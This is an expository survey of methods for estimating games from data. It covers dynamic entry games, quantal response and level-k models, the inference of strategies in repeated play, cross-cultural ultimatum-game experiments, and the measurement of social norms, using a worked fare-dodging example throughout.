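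*Dynamic Games in Empirical Industrial Organization* describes how economists have dealt with this. In a dynamic game, a firm weighs today's profit against the effect of its decision on future profits. Researchers usually look for a Markov perfect equilibrium, in which firms respond only to current conditions that affect payoffs, such as the number of open shops. This rules out many equilibria, including those in which firms punish a competitor for something it did years ago.

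The two-step method still works. The researcher first measures how often firms enter and leave under each set of conditions and how the conditions change. The researcher can then use these measurements to calculate the future profits a firm should expect from each choice, given any proposed payoffs, and look for the payoffs that best explain the firms' choices. Economists have used this method to estimate games that are too complex for them to solve.

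When firms all move at once, the number of combinations of moves each must consider grows quickly with the number of firms. If ten firms can each stay put or switch, each has to consider 512 combinations of moves by its nine rivals. In continuous-time models, firms get the chance to move at random moments, and two firms practically never get it at the same time, so only nine moves by rivals are possible at any moment. Blevins (2025), in *Identification and Estimation of Continuous-Time Dynamic Discrete Choice Games*, adds that sequential moves often better reflect how firms behave and leave fewer equilibria.

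Researchers using ordinary dynamic models usually assume that firms make decisions as often as the data are collected, such as once a year. Earlier continuous-time studies also took the rate of decisions as known. Blevins shows under what conditions a researcher can estimate the rate, even from records taken at fixed intervals. This is difficult because a firm that rarely enters new towns may consider it every week and nearly always decide against it, or consider it once in ten years and usually go ahead. The difference affects the estimated payoffs. Using well-known data on when a bus company replaced its engines, Blevins found that letting the rate of decisions vary with mileage can avoid bias in the estimated costs.

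Having players move one at a time does not completely remove multiple equilibria. Blevins and Jeong (2026), in *Multiplicity and Uniqueness of Equilibria in Continuous-Time Dynamic Discrete Games*, searched for equilibria in a game between two identical firms, using 100 million combinations of payoffs and other settings. They found more than one equilibrium in 3.3% of all cases, and in 16% of realistic cases in which the market was profitable for one firm but not for two. When there was more than one equilibrium, there were usually three. Two are mirror images in which one firm dominates the other, and the third, in which the firms behave alike, is unstable.

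Blevins and Jeong then simulated 500 datasets in which one firm dominated, and tried to recover the payoffs. One method solved the game again for each set of payoffs it tried, and treated the solution it found as the only one. Its average estimates were 1.1 for a lone firm's profit and 2.9 for the cost of entry, when the true value of both was 2. The calculation started from a guess that treated the firms alike, so it could find only the equilibrium in which they behave alike. The two-step method was almost exactly right on average because it started from the observed behaviour. However, it requires the firms in every market to play the same equilibrium, and Blevins and Jeong simulated the data that way.

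### Signs that the estimates are wrong

Firms may not play the same equilibrium in every town. Suppose that two identical firms, A and B, each have a base payoff of 2.75 and lose 5.5 if the other enters. In one equilibrium, A enters 90% of the time and B 10%. In another, the rates are reversed. If firms play the first equilibrium in three quarters of the towns and the second in the rest, A enters 70% of towns in the pooled data and B enters 30%. If the researcher already knows the base payoff from towns that only one of the firms could enter, the two-step method would estimate that B's presence lowers A's payoff by 6.3 and that A's presence lowers B's by 5.1.

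Under private information with independent shocks, firms' decisions should be unrelated among towns that are alike. With entry rates of 70% and 30%, both firms should be present in 21% of towns, but here both are present in only 9%. Given such a large shortfall, the researcher should suspect that the data mix several equilibria. With repeated observations of each town, the researcher can estimate the rates separately, and Blevins and Jeong mention work on formal tests. The order in which firms arrived, or an informal agreement to divide up the region, might explain which equilibrium firms play in each town.

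Firms may also appear in the same towns more often than expected. This suggests that the towns differ in ways the researcher hasn't measured, such as whether they have a new factory that attracts both firms. Ciliberto and Tamer allowed for this and found that the unobserved parts of airlines' profits were related. If a dataset has both problems, their effects may cancel out, so finding that firms' decisions are unrelated doesn't rule out either problem.

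Unmeasured differences can badly distort the estimated effect of a rival. Suppose the rival in the depot example built its depots in prosperous areas, and prosperity adds 0.5 to our firm's payoff in the near towns. The true loss from a rival is then 2.62 rather than the estimated 1.62, because our firm avoids the near towns despite their prosperity. In dynamic games, researchers can also mistake a lasting unmeasured advantage for a cost of entry, because both make firms stay where they are.

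The exclusion restriction can fail even if the towns are equally prosperous. Jeong assumes that an airline's presence at an airport affects only its own profit, which is hard to reconcile with Ciliberto and Tamer's finding that an airline with a larger presence does more damage to its competitors. In the depot example, the rival might charge lower prices near its depot. Suppose our firm's base payoff is 0.61, and competing with the rival reduces it by 1 in the far towns and 1.44 in the near ones. Our firm would still enter 60% of the far towns and 40% of the near ones. We cannot distinguish this from a constant loss of 1.62 using the entry records, but we might be able to using the rival's price lists.

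## Estimating play when people make errors or reason only a few steps

In the entry models with private information, firms' choices look partly random to the researcher although no firm makes a mistake. Much the same mathematics can describe people who do make mistakes, as players do in a quantal response equilibrium. Most researchers use the logit version, which Bland and Turocy (2024), in *Quantal response equilibrium as a structural model for estimation*, define as follows. The probability that player i chooses action j is

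exp(λuᵢⱼ) / (the same quantity added up over all of player i's actions).

Here uᵢⱼ is the average payoff from action j, given how the other players behave, including their errors. When the precision λ is zero, everyone chooses at random. As λ grows without limit, play approaches a Nash equilibrium.

### The ticket game with errors

Let p again be the probability of a check and q the probability that the passenger dodges. Dodging beats paying by 2 − 20p on average, and checking beats not checking by 5q − 1, so the formula gives

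log(q / (1 − q)) = λ(2 − 20p)
log(p / (1 − p)) = λ(5q − 1).

Both lines must hold at once. With a precision of 0.2, they do when passengers dodge the fare on 17% of trips and inspectors check 49%. At that dodging rate, a check loses the inspector only about 0.14 on average, so his choice is close to even. The passenger has more at stake, since dodging costs about 9.9 on average against a fare of 2, so most passengers pay.

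If the operator doubles the fine to 40, inspections halve in the Nash equilibrium and dodging stays at 20%. In the logit model, where passengers need not be indifferent between paying and dodging, dodging falls from 17% to about 4%. Inspections fall only from 49% to 46%, since inspectors still have little to gain from choosing one option over the other. Thefts also fell under the heavier punishment in Rauhut and Junker's experiment.

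An analyst who mistakes one kind of play for the other can draw badly wrong conclusions. Suppose passengers and inspectors behave as in the logit model with the original fine, but the analyst assumes a Nash equilibrium. The analyst sees inspectors check 49% of trips, assumes passengers are indifferent, and infers that being caught is only about twice as bad as paying the fare, when it is ten times as bad. The analyst would also tell the operator that a higher fine will not reduce dodging, when doubling it would cut dodging by more than three quarters.

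Greater precision does not bring play steadily closer to the Nash equilibrium. The dodging rate falls from 50% at a precision of zero to 17% at 0.2 and 2% at 1, then rises back towards 20%, reaching 17% again at 15. A researcher who knew only the dogding rate could not tell a precision of 0.2 from one of 15, but could do so from the inspection rate, which is 49% at 0.2 and 11% at 15.

### Two ways to fit the precision

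The quicker way to estimate precision is to plug the observed frequencies into the formula. If inspectors check 49.3% of trips, dodging is on average 7.86 worse than paying. Passengers dodge on 17.2% of trips, so the log odds of dodging are log(0.172/0.828) = −1.57. Dividing −1.57 by −7.86 gives 0.2, the true precision.

With exact figures, the inspector's choices give the same precision as the passenger's. But if chance had lowered the recorded inspection rate by one percentage point, the inspector's choices would have given a precision of nearly 0.5, while the passenger's would have given 0.21. Nearly all the information about precision comes from the player with more at stake, in this case the passenger.

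With this method, as with the two-step method for entry games, the researcher never solves the game. Alternatively, a computer can solve it by starting from random play at a precision of zero, tracing how the equilibrium changes as precision rises, and stopping at the point that makes the observed choices most likely.

Bland and Turocy prove that the two methods give the same estimate if the observed frequencies are a quantal response equilibrium. Real frequencies rarely are, and the estimates can then differ greatly. In an experiment by Ochs, one player wanted the two choices to match and the other wanted them to differ. Matching on "up" and "left" paid the first player 4, and every other success paid 1. In the Nash equilibrium, the first player chooses "up" half of the time and the second chooses "left" 20% of the time. The two methods gave similar precisions for rounds 17 to 48. For the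 last four rounds, solving the game gave an infinite precision, which means Nash play, while plugging in the frequencies gave a precision of zero, which means random play.

The players had chosen "up" 45.5% of the time and "left" 28.5%, which is quite close to the Nash equilibrium. Given those frequencies, "up" was the better choice for the first player and "left" for the second. Each player chose the better action less than half of the time, so the plug-in estimate was that payoffs had no influence on them. Near a mixed equilibrium, the two actions have almost equal payoffs, and a small shift in frequencies can reverse which is better. Four rounds are also too few to say much about how people play.

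Bland and Turocy also simulated auctions in which the bidders' true precision was 16. Solving the game recovered this value almost exactly. The plug-in method gave a typical estimate of 12.9 when the bidders valued the goods less and 15.0 when they valued them more. A researcher using the plug-in method to compare the two auctions could wrongly conclude that people bid more carefully for valuable goods, although the simulated bidders were equally careful in both.

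Researchers have preferred the plug-in method because large games can take very long to solve. Bland and Turocy argue that tracing the equilibrium works for more games than many had assumed, and the free software Gambit can do the tracing. The plug-in method is still a useful check, because if the two methods give very different answers, the data are probably not close to any quantal response equilibrium.

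### Reasoning a few steps ahead

Players in a quantal response equilibrium make errors, but they know exactly how often everyone else chooses each action. That is a strong assumption for people seeing a game for the first time. In level-k models, players instead predict what others will do using a few steps of reasoning. A level-0 player chooses at random, a level-1 player chooses the best response to level-0 play, a level-2 player chooses the best response to level-1 play, and so on.

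In the ticket game, a level-1 passenger expects a check half the time. Dodging would cost 10 on average, so this passenger pays. A level-1 inspector expects half the passengers to dodge, so this inspector checks. A level-2 passenger is certain of a check and also pays. A level-2 inspector expects everyone to pay and doesn't check. A level-3 passenger foresees this and dodges.

Cognitive hierarchy models change one assumption by having each player respond to a mixture of all the lower levels, in their true proportions, instead of only the level immediately below. If the levels are equally common, a level-2 inspector faces equal numbers of level-0 passengers, half of whom dodge, and level-1 passengers, who all pay. This inspector expects 25% of passengers to dodge, which is above the 20% that makes a check worthwhile, and so checks. A level-3 inspector expects one in six to dodge, or about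 17%, and does not check.

| Level | Passenger, level-k | Inspector, level-k | Passenger, cognitive hierarchy | Inspector, cognitive hierarchy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | random | random | random | random |
| 1 | pays | checks | pays | checks |
| 2 | pays | does not check | pays | checks |
| 3 | dodges | does not check | pays | does not check |

The population's behaviour depends on how common each level is. If 32% of people are at level 0, 42% at level 1 and 26% at level 2, the level-k model predicts dodging on 16% of trips and checks on 58%. These rates are fairly close to the logit model's, but unlike in the logit model, doubling the fine doesn't change them, because passengers above level 0 already pay the fare and level-0 passengers ignore the fine.

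### Which model predicts best

*Predicting Human Behavior in Unrepeated, Simultaneous-Move Games* (Wright and Leyton-Brown, 2013) compared these models on data from ten earlier experiments. The pooled data contain 13,863 choices in 142 two-player games, most with three actions per player. Participants played each game without a chance to learn from its outcome.

Wright and Leyton-Brown scored each model on how well it predicted choices that had not been used to estimate it. They divided the games into ten parts, estimated the model on nine of them and used it to predict choices in the tenth, repeating this until every part had served as the test. They ran the whole procedure ten times, each with a different division. A model scored well if it assigned high probability to the choices people made. All the choices from a game stayed in the same part, so a model was never estimated using data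 from the game it was predicting.

In 82% of the games, at least one player chose an action that has zero probability in every Nash equilibrium. A single such choice would have ruled out the theory, so Wright and Leyton-Brown let players choose at random some of the time. Even with this change, Nash equilibrium predicted worse than every other model in eight of the ten experiments, and in the best-fitting version players chose at random well over half the time. The model did unusually well in one experiment whose participants were senior students of finance and accounting.

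Quantal response equilibrium did better than the level-k and cognitive hierarchy models on some datasets and worse on others. Quantal level-k, which combines errors with limited reasoning, generally did better than models with only one of the two. The shares of 32%, 42% and 26% come from this model, which has five parameters. Oddly, its estimates suggested that level-2 players thought level-1 players had a precision of only 0.05, when it was actually 0.16. Wright and Leyton-Brown suspected that the model was approximating a cognitive hierarchy, since an imprecise level-1 player behaves much like a mixture of levels 0 and 1.

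They then tried many variants and recommended a cognitive hierarchy with logit errors, in which a single number, the average level, determines how common each level is. With two parameters, it predicted slightly better than quantal level-k did with five. The estimated average level was 1.12 and the estimated precision was 0.20, with payoffs measured in US cents. At that precision, a person with two options picks the one worth 5 cents more 73% of the time. The precision would be 20 if payoffs were measured in dollars, so it is a coincidence that 0.20 matches the precision in the ticket game.

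An average level of 1.12 implies that about a third of people are at level 0, far more than most researchers assume. Perhaps many people choose without thinking about the other player. Some of the behaviour classed as level 0 may also be behaviour that the model can't describe in any other way. The estimates depend on the model. For the cognitive hierarchy without errors, Wright and Leyton-Brown put the average level between 0.70 and 0.76, about half the often-cited 1.5 that the model's inventors suggested.

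### Recovering payoffs that the researcher already knows

A model can predict well with the wrong payoffs, so researchers also need to test the estimated payoffs in experiments where the true ones are known. In *From Behavioral Theories to Econometrics*, Noti (2021) used data from 12 games with two actions for each player, which groups of eight people had played for 200 rounds in 108 sessions. She hid one payoff at a time, estimated it from the players' choices and the remaining payoffs, and compared the estimate with the true value.

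In the ticket game, this would mean treating the fine, F, as unknown. If the researcher knows the fare and the precision, the first logit equation becomes −1.57 = 0.2 × (2 − 0.493F), which gives a fine of 20. Assuming Nash equilibrium would instead give a fine of about 4.

Noti compared six theories, including Nash equilibrium and quantal response equilibrium. In action sampling, players remember a few of their opponents' past moves and choose the best response to them. In payoff sampling, they try each action several times and keep the one with the higher total payoff. In impulse balance, they drift towards whichever action would have given a higher payoff last time, and losses count double. The quantal regret method searches for payoffs that would leave players with little regret, meaning they could not have gained much more by sticking to one action throughout. The payoffs in these games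 ran from 0 to 22. The typical error in the table gives extra weight to large misses.

| Theory | Typical error | Estimates within 3 of the true payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Quantal regret | 2.32 | 81% |
| Action sampling | 2.39 | 85% |
| Payoff sampling | 2.59 | 85% |
| Impulse balance | 2.81 | 82% |
| Quantal response equilibrium | 2.82 | 83% |
| Nash equilibrium | 3.41 | 69% |

Every alternative did better than Nash equilibrium, though by less than the ticket game might suggest. Quantal regret's estimates were rarely far off, but they came within 3 of the true payoff slightly less often than those of the other four alternatives. The comparison somewhat favours quantal response equilibrium and the two sampling theories, because their precision and sample sizes came from earlier fits to the same experiments with every payoff known. A researcher in the field would not have such fits.

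Noti did not test models of limited reasoning, which are meant for first encounters with a game. Chui, Hartline and Wright (2023), in *Non-Strategic Econometrics (for Initial Play)*, ran a similar test on people who played 24 different games once each on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. The researchers treated each payoff as a quantity of a good, multiplied by a hidden value per unit, plus a payment. The players saw only the totals. Because the payments are known, the hidden value can be told apart from precision.

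When the true value was 5, estimates that assumed Nash equilibrium were off by more than ten times that value on average. Estimates based on quantal response equilibrium were off by 14%, and those based on the cognitive hierarchy with errors, which had predicted choices so well for Wright and Leyton-Brown, were off by 193%. When the true value was 80, the three models' estimates were off by 20%, 10% and 8%, respectively.

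The cognitive hierarchy's weakness was that its level-0 people choose at random, so their choices reveal nothing about their payoffs. Chui and colleagues replaced them with people who ignore the other player's reasoning but still look at the payoffs, for instance by favouring the action with the best possible outcome or the one with the least bad. In the ticket game, a passenger who looks only at the worst outcome pays the fare, because the fine is larger, and one who looks only at the best outcome dodges it. With this change, the cognitive hierarchy's error fell to between 5% and 6% for every value tested. Quantal response equilibrium was nearly as accurate once it included such people, with its errors falling from 10% to 14% down to 6% to 8%. Describing unstrategic people well therefore mattered more for estimating payoffs than choosing between the two strategic models. But a model in which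 nobody was strategic did worse than either of the improved models, with errors of 11% to 14%.

### Inferring strategies from sequences of moves

When the same people meet repeatedly, their average rate of cooperation shows little about the strategies they are using. One player in a repeated prisoner's dilemma may follow tit-for-tat, which starts by cooperating and then copies the partner's last move. Another may follow grim trigger, which cooperates until the partner defects and then defects for good. If their partners always cooperate, both players will too, and an observer couldn't tell which strategy each was using.

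Engle-Warnick, McCausland and Miller (2004), in *The Ghost in the Machine*, describe each strategy as a small machine with a few internal states. Tit-for-tat has a friendly state and a hostile one, and the partner's last move determines its current state. Grim trigger has the same two states but stays in the hostile one once it enters it. To allow for errors, they assume the machine takes its prescribed action only with some probability, such as 85%.

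Suppose a partner defects in round 2 of a five-round game and otherwise cooperates. Tit-for-tat prescribes defecting only in round 3, and grim trigger prescribes it in rounds 3, 4 and 5. If the player defects only in round 3, all five moves fit tit-for-tat, but grim trigger requires two errors. With an error rate of 0.15 per move, the sequence is about 32 times as likely under tit-for-tat as under grim trigger, since (0.85/0.15)² ≈ 32. Unconditional cooperation requires only one error, so it remains plausible until the partner defects again.

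The same reasoning gives the share of a population that follows each strategy. Suppose many players have had such a partner, and 57% of them cooperate in round 4. If they all follow either tit-for-tat or grim trigger, and make errors 15% of the time, then 60% follow tit-for-tat, because 0.6 × 85% + 0.4 × 15% = 57%. The economists Dal Bó and Fréchette use this method, starting from a list of strategies and estimating how common each one is. The estimates depend on which strategies are on the list. If some of these players were unconditional cooperators, the calculation would wrongly include them in the share that follows tit-for-tat.

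Engle-Warnick and colleagues avoid a fixed list by estimating the number of machines, their states and their error rates together. They tested the method on eight simulated players, half following tit-for-tat and half grim trigger. Given that there were two strategies, it sorted all eight players correctly. However, it assigned a 77% probability to there being three strategies.

They then applied it to 44 students in Montreal, each of whom played 20 repeated games with changing partners. Each game had an 80% chance of continuing after every round. Each player earned 90 a round if both cooperated and 60 if both defected. If only one defected, the defector earned 180 and the cooperator nothing. The analysis pointed to two types of strategy among the students, which rewarded cooperation and punished defection, but not harshly enough to make cooperation an equilibrium.

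Tit-for-tat has this weakness in their game. Two cooperators can expect 450 each, since a game lasts five rounds on average. A player who alternates between defecting and cooperating against tit-for-tat can expect 500, because they lose less from one round of punishment than they gain from the next defection. Against grim trigger, a player who defects from the start can expect only 420. The sequences of moves suggest that many of the students simply missed a chance to exploit their partners. An economist who assumed equilibrium might instead have concluded from their cooperation that they feared lasting punishment or valued cooperation for its own sake.

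### Choosing a model

Players may also respond to what just happened without forming any view of how often it happens. *Inverse Learning in 2×2 Games* uses this assumption for traffic, where each driver gives a logit response to the other driver's last move. In the ticket game, a passenger who has just met an inspector would expect to meet another, and one who has just travelled unchecked would expect to travel unchecked again. The table compares this model with the others, using a precision of 0.2 in every model that includes errors. The level-k model has the same shares as before, and the cognitive hierarchy has an average level of 1.12.

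| Model | Dodging, fine of 20 | Dodging, fine of 40 | Checks, fine of 20 | Checks, fine of 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nash equilibrium | 20% | 20% | 10% | 5% |
| Quantal response equilibrium | 17% | 4% | 49% | 46% |
| Level-k without errors | 16% | 16% | 58% | 58% |
| Cognitive hierarchy with errors | 27% | 18% | 54% | 53% |
| Logit response to the last move | 30% | 29% | 52% | 52% |

The cognitive hierarchy with errors is the best starting point for modelling people who are new to a situation, such as passengers in the first week of a new ticketing system. Wright and Leyton-Brown advise estimating its parameters separately for each application, because people differ. If the aim is to learn payoffs as well as predict choices, the model should also include people who look at their own payoffs but don't reason strategically.

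Quantal response equilibrium suits people who have played often enough to know roughly what others do but still make mistakes. Noti's results are a reason to try the sampling theories as well, particularly when people learn the odds from a few experiences of their own, as most tram passengers presumably do. A model in which players respond to the last move is plausible only if they see that move and have short memories. If the same two people play each other repeatedly, it is better to look for strategies in the sequence of moves than to fit any of these models to average rates.

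Nash equilibrium is still a reasonable assumption for experienced players with a lot at stake, such as airlines choosing routes. It is riskier for the ticket game, because the inspector loses so little from a wrong decision. Even at a precision of 10, fifty times the value in the table, the logit model predicts dodging on 16% of trips, compared with 20% in Nash equilibrium.

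## Measuring social norms and including them in payoffs

People in different societies can behave quite differently in a game played for the same money, which suggests that they differ in what they value or think proper. The best-known evidence comes from the ultimatum game. One player, the proposer, offers the other, the responder, a share of a sum of money. If the responder accepts, they divide the money that way; otherwise neither gets anything. Responders who cared only about money would accept any offer, so a proposer who knew this would offer as little as possible. University students instead offer 40% to 45% on average, and refuse offers of 20% about half of the time.

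### The same game in 15 societies

In the mid-1990s, the anthropologist Joseph Henrich ran the ultimatum game with the Machiguenga, who farm small plots in the Peruvian Amazon. They offered 26% of the money on average, and responders refused only one of 21 offers. Graduate students in Los Angeles offered 48% under the same rules.

Henrich, Boyd and colleagues (2005, *"Economic man" in cross-cultural perspective*) tested whether the Machiguenga were an exception by running the ultimatum game with 564 pairs of people in 15 small-scale societies of foragers, herders and farmers. Each pair played once, anonymously, to divide at least a day's wages. Average offers ranged from about a quarter of the money to 58%, and proposers did not commonly offer the smallest possible amount in any society. In many places, people played in a way that resembled a local custom.

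| Society | Average offer | Offers refused | Local custom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lamalera, Indonesia | 58% | not tested with real offers | Whaling crews divide each catch into fixed shares |
| Aché, Paraguay | 48% | 0 of 51 | Hunters give their catch to the other households |
| Au, Papua New Guinea | 43% | 8 of 30 | Accepting a large gift puts the receiver in the giver's debt |
| Hadza, Tanzania | 33% | 13 of 55 | People share meat reluctantly, for fear of gossip and exclusion |
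| Machiguenga, Peru | 26% | 1 of 21 | Families rarely cooperate with other families |

The Au and their neighbours the Gnau often offered more than half, and refused such offers about as often as low ones.

When the Orma of Kenya played a public goods game, they called it the harambee game, after the collections they hold to build schools and roads. Players contribute to a common fund, the researcher increases it, and everyone gets an equal share. Richer households are supposed to give more to a harambee, and richer players gave more in the game. Wealth made no difference to their offers in the ultimatum game, which they did not connect with the harambee. Only 24 people played the public goods game, but the result suggests that they were following a rule for a familiar situation, not just being generous by temperament.

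High offers in the ultimatum game may reflect fear of refusal. Henrich and colleagues calculated which offer would have earned proposers the most, given how often responders refused. Wherever they could calculate it, the average offer was higher than the most profitable one, though very pessimistic beliefs about refusals could explain much of the gap. Such beliefs matter less in the dictator game, where the other player has to accept whatever the dictator decides. The three societies that played it still gave away 20% to 32% of the stake. In the ultimatum game, the Achuar and Quichua, who live side by side in Ecuador, offered 43% and 25%, although the researcher paired them at random and so both groups faced the same chance of refusal.

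Two scores for each society accounted for 47% of the variation in average offers. One measured how far people's livelihoods depended on cooperating outside the close family. The other combined market exchange, settlement size and political complexity. The estimated formula was

average offer (%) = 26.1 + 2.1 × cooperation score + 1.2 × market score.

Lamalera scored 7 and 9, which gives a prediction of 52%. The Machiguenga scored 1 and 4.5, which gives 34%. The formula ranks the two correctly but underestimates the difference between them.

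The scores were subjective, because the fieldworkers set them by standing in a line and swapping places until they agreed on the order of their societies. Within each society, people who did more wage labour did not consistently offer more than others. If markets make people fairer, they seem to do so by changing a community's norms rather than through each person's own experience of trading.

### The second round

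Procedures also varied between sites. The researcher who worked with the Aché compared the game to the way they share the fat of a hunted animal, which may have prompted them to be generous. Henrich and colleagues reply that researchers who used the same procedure in several places still found large differences between them. But Ensminger and Henrich (2014), in *Introduction, Project History, and Guide to the Volume*, concede that working without a strict protocol was a mistake, though probably a necessary one when nobody knew whether such experiments were feasible.

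The researchers organised a second round with common scripts and tests of whether players understood the rules. *Markets, Religion, Community Size, and the Evolution of Fairness and Punishment* (Henrich, 2010) gives results for 2,148 people in 15 populations, ten of them new. This time, they measured market integration by the share of food calories that households bought. In communities where this share was 20 percentage points higher, people offered 2 to 3.4 percentage points more, after allowing for age, income, education and other differences. Christians and Muslims offered roughly 6 to 10 points more than others, though the estimate was imprecise for the dictator game. People in larger communities were more willing to give up money to punish low offers.

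Players might also have been generous to impress the researcher. Ensminger and Henrich describe a version of the dictator game in which even the researcher could not find out what each person gave. This added anonymity made little difference among the Orma and the Samburu in Kenya but had a larger effect in rural Missouri.

The link with markets is thus not just an accident of the first round's scores. But both rounds compared communities at a single point in time, so they cannot show whether markets teach people to treat strangers fairly or whether communities that already do so find it easier to trade.

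### Preferences over outcomes or norms about actions

One way to model such behaviour is to give each person a preference for fair outcomes. In a well-known version by the economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt, a player who gets x while the other gets y has a payoff of

x − a(y − x) if the other player gets more,
x − b(x − y) if the other player gets less.

Here a measures how much the player minds being behind, and b measures how much the player minds being ahead. A responder who accepts 2 out of 10 gets a payoff of 2 − 6a, so a responder who refuses must have an a above 1/3. A dictator gets a payoff of 10 − 10b from keeping everything and 5 from sharing equally, so a dictator who shares equally must have a b of at least 1/2.

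The great advantage of this approach is that a researcher can estimate a and b in one game and predict behaviour in any other game with known payoffs, without studying local customs. Such models have explained students' behaviour well and fit evidence that people give more when giving costs them less. Other models add reciprocity, in which players reward kindness and punish unkindness. Societies may simply differ in how strong these preferences are.

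The Au and Gnau are a problem for the Fehr–Schmidt formula, though. A responder who refuses an offer of 6 out of 10 must have a b (the weight on being ahead) above 3, and anyone with a b that high would throw away their own money just to reduce their lead.

The alternative, an approach that Ross considers closer to sociology, is to treat a norm as a fact about the group, which individuals follow to differing degrees. The payoff from an action is then

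β × money + γ × N,

where N is how appropriate the group considers the action, β is the weight a person puts on money and γ the weight they put on the norm. The best argument for this approach is that people often change their behaviour when only the description of a choice changes. Its main drawback is that the researcher has to measure N afresh for each situation, because there is no general theory of what people will consider appropriate.

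A researcher can separate the two approaches by keeping the outcomes the same and changing how people reach them. Preferences over outcomes then predict no change in behaviour, while the norm model predicts a change if the ratings change. The researcher can also change what the other person receives while the ratings stay the same. If people respond, they care about the outcome itself. A third test uses a dictator who has earned the money. If people then think it proper to keep everything, someone who shares only because of the norm should stop sharing, while someone who likes equality should continue.

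### Paying people to agree on what is appropriate

In *Identifying Social Norms Using Coordination Games*, Krupka and Weber (2013) measured N separately from behaviour. They asked 199 people to rate every action open to a dictator, from "very socially inappropriate" (−1) to "very socially appropriate" (1). Raters earned a bonus if their rating of a randomly chosen action matched the most common one in their session, so they had a reason to report what they thought others would consider appropriate rather than their own opinion.

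In the standard version of the game, the dictator started with $10 and could give some away. In the "bully" version, both players started with $5 and the dictator could give or take. The possible outcomes were identical, but raters judged taking more harshly than failing to give.

| Final division (dictator, other) | Standard rating | Bully rating |
|---|---|---|
| $10, $0 | −0.80 | −0.90 |
| $8, $2 | −0.44 | −0.67 |
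| $6, $4 | 0.14 | −0.09 |
| $5, $5 | 0.87 | 0.93 |

Krupka and Weber predicted that more people would divide the money equally in the bully version. They also predicted that more of the others would take everything, since taking a little was already inappropriate. The Fehr–Schmidt formula predicts no difference between the two versions. The choices of a separate group of 106 dictators confirmed both of Krupka and Weber's predictions. Leaving aside the few who gave more than half, 17% divided the money equally in the standard version and 37% in the bully version. Among those who left the other person less than half, 40% left nothing in the standard version and 52% in the bully version.

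The estimated weights were 0.656 per dollar and 1.858 per rating point, so people would give up 2 × 1.858/0.656 = $5.66 to do something very appropriate instead of something very inappropriate. The estimate was almost the same, $5.68, for an earlier experiment in which dictators could take the $10 and leave without the other person hearing of the game. Raters considered leaving much less inappropriate than playing and keeping everything (−0.07 against −0.82), and sharing fell by about half when dictators could leave.

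In a third experiment, with $5 to divide, the estimate was only $2.67, and weights from the $10 games predicted too much sharing. People may judge appropriateness relative to the amount at stake, so applying weights from small stakes to large ones is risky.

### Measuring how far people follow rules

These weights describe an average person. To measure differences between individuals, Kimbrough and Vostroknutov (2015), in *Norms Make Preferences Social*, had people walk a figure across a screen past five red traffic lights. The instructions included a rule to wait for green, with no penalty for breaking it. Waiting at every light cost a participant about €2 of a possible €6 and helped nobody else, so a preference for fair outcomes gives no reason to wait.

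Participants then played a public goods game in groups of four. Without telling them, the researchers had grouped them by how long they had waited. Groups of rule-followers, who had waited longest, kept up their contributions over ten rounds, while contributions in groups of rule-breakers soon declined.

In randomly mixed groups, an individual's waiting time did not predict contributions. Kimbrough and Vostroknutov conclude that the norm is to contribute as long as others do, and that the task measures something other than kindness. If it measured kindness, rule-followers should have given more in any group.

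In other games, rule-followers gave more in the dictator game, returned a larger share of the money entrusted to them, and refused more offers in the ultimatum game. They did not make higher ultimatum offers, perhaps because even people who don't care about norms have to consider the risk of refusal.

People may wait at a red light because they respect rules or because they think others expect it. *Why people follow rules* (Gächter, Molleman and Nosenzo, 2025) uses online experiments with 14,034 people to separate such reasons, and explains conformity by respect for rules, incentives, social expectations and concern for others. The distinction matters because, for example, tram passengers who pay out of respect for rules should keep paying when they learn that many others dodge the fare, while those who pay because others expect it may stop.

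### Working out the weight on a norm

With ratings and choices from two framings, the weights take only a few lines to calculate. Suppose people can either keep 10 or share it equally. In one framing, the average rating for sharing is 1.7 points above that for keeping, and 40% share. In the other, the gap is 1.1 points and 30% share. Sharing costs 5, so with logit choices

log(0.4/0.6) = −0.405 = 1.7γ − 5β
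log(0.3/0.7) = −0.847 = 1.1γ − 5β.

Subtracting the second line from the first gives 0.442 = 0.6γ, so γ is 0.74. Either line then gives a β of 0.33. One rating point is therefore worth 0.74/0.33, or about 2.2 units of money. Both weights include precision, so it cancels out of the ratio.

The model predicts that 22% would share if a third framing reduced the gap to 0.5, and that only 45% would share at the largest possible gap of 2. Researchers could test the first prediction on new participants.

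Estimating γ precisely requires a lot of data. With 100 people in each framing, the 95% interval for γ would run from about −0.2 to 1.7, so the researcher could not rule out that the norm has no effect. With 1,000 in each, it would run from about 0.4 to 1.05.

The calculation also assumes that people don't value equality for its own sake. If they do, and this adds 1 to the payoff from sharing in both framings, the extra 1 cancels in the subtraction and γ is still 0.74. But β rises to 0.53, so a rating point is worth only 1.4 units of money. To estimate a taste for equality separately, the researcher would have to vary the cost of sharing and check that the ratings stayed the same.

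Suppose a norm in the ticket game makes dodging feel worse by 1, whether or not an inspector comes. In the Nash equilibrium, passengers are willing to mix when 20p + 1 = 2, so inspections fall from 10% to 5%. Dodging stays at 20%, as it did when the fine doubled. An analyst who didn't know about the norm would conclude that the fine feels like 40. The norm reduces dodging in the logit model with a precision of 0.2, but only from 17% to 15%.

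### Where the ratings can mislead

People may use their ratings to justify choices they have already made. If dictators keep the money and then rate keeping it as acceptable, their ratings will predict their choices without having caused them. Krupka and Weber avoided this by taking ratings and choices from different people. Erkut, Nosenzo and Sefton (2014), in a follow-up also called *Identifying Social Norms Using Coordination Games*, took ratings from dictators, recipients and people with no stake in the game, and found that the norms were stable across these groups, which makes self-serving ratings less of a worry, at least in the dictator game.

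Researchers can also choose a norm to suit the results. Kimbrough and Vostroknutov first worked out which norms would explain their participants' behaviour, and later asked 205 other people for ratings. The ratings largely agreed with those norms, but they would have been stronger evidence if collected beforehand. The comparisons with local customs in the 15 societies have a similar weakness. The Aché and the Hadza both share meat, and somebody who knew only that might have wrongly predicted high offers from both.

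Norms may also differ within a group, and an average rating can hide this. In the standard dictator game, 43% of raters called giving away all $10 very appropriate and 26% called it very inappropriate, but the average rating was 0.18, which looks like mild approval. Paying people to match the most common rating may hide even more disagreement, because someone who rejects the majority's norm still earns more by giving the majority's rating.

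An average can still predict the total fairly well. With the weights calculated above, if half of a group sees a gap of 2 and the other half a gap of 0.2, 32% will share, compared with 30% if everyone sees the average gap of 1.1. But 45% of the first half will share and only 18% of the second. A campaign that appeals to the norm might persuade people who already accept it and have no effect on the rest.

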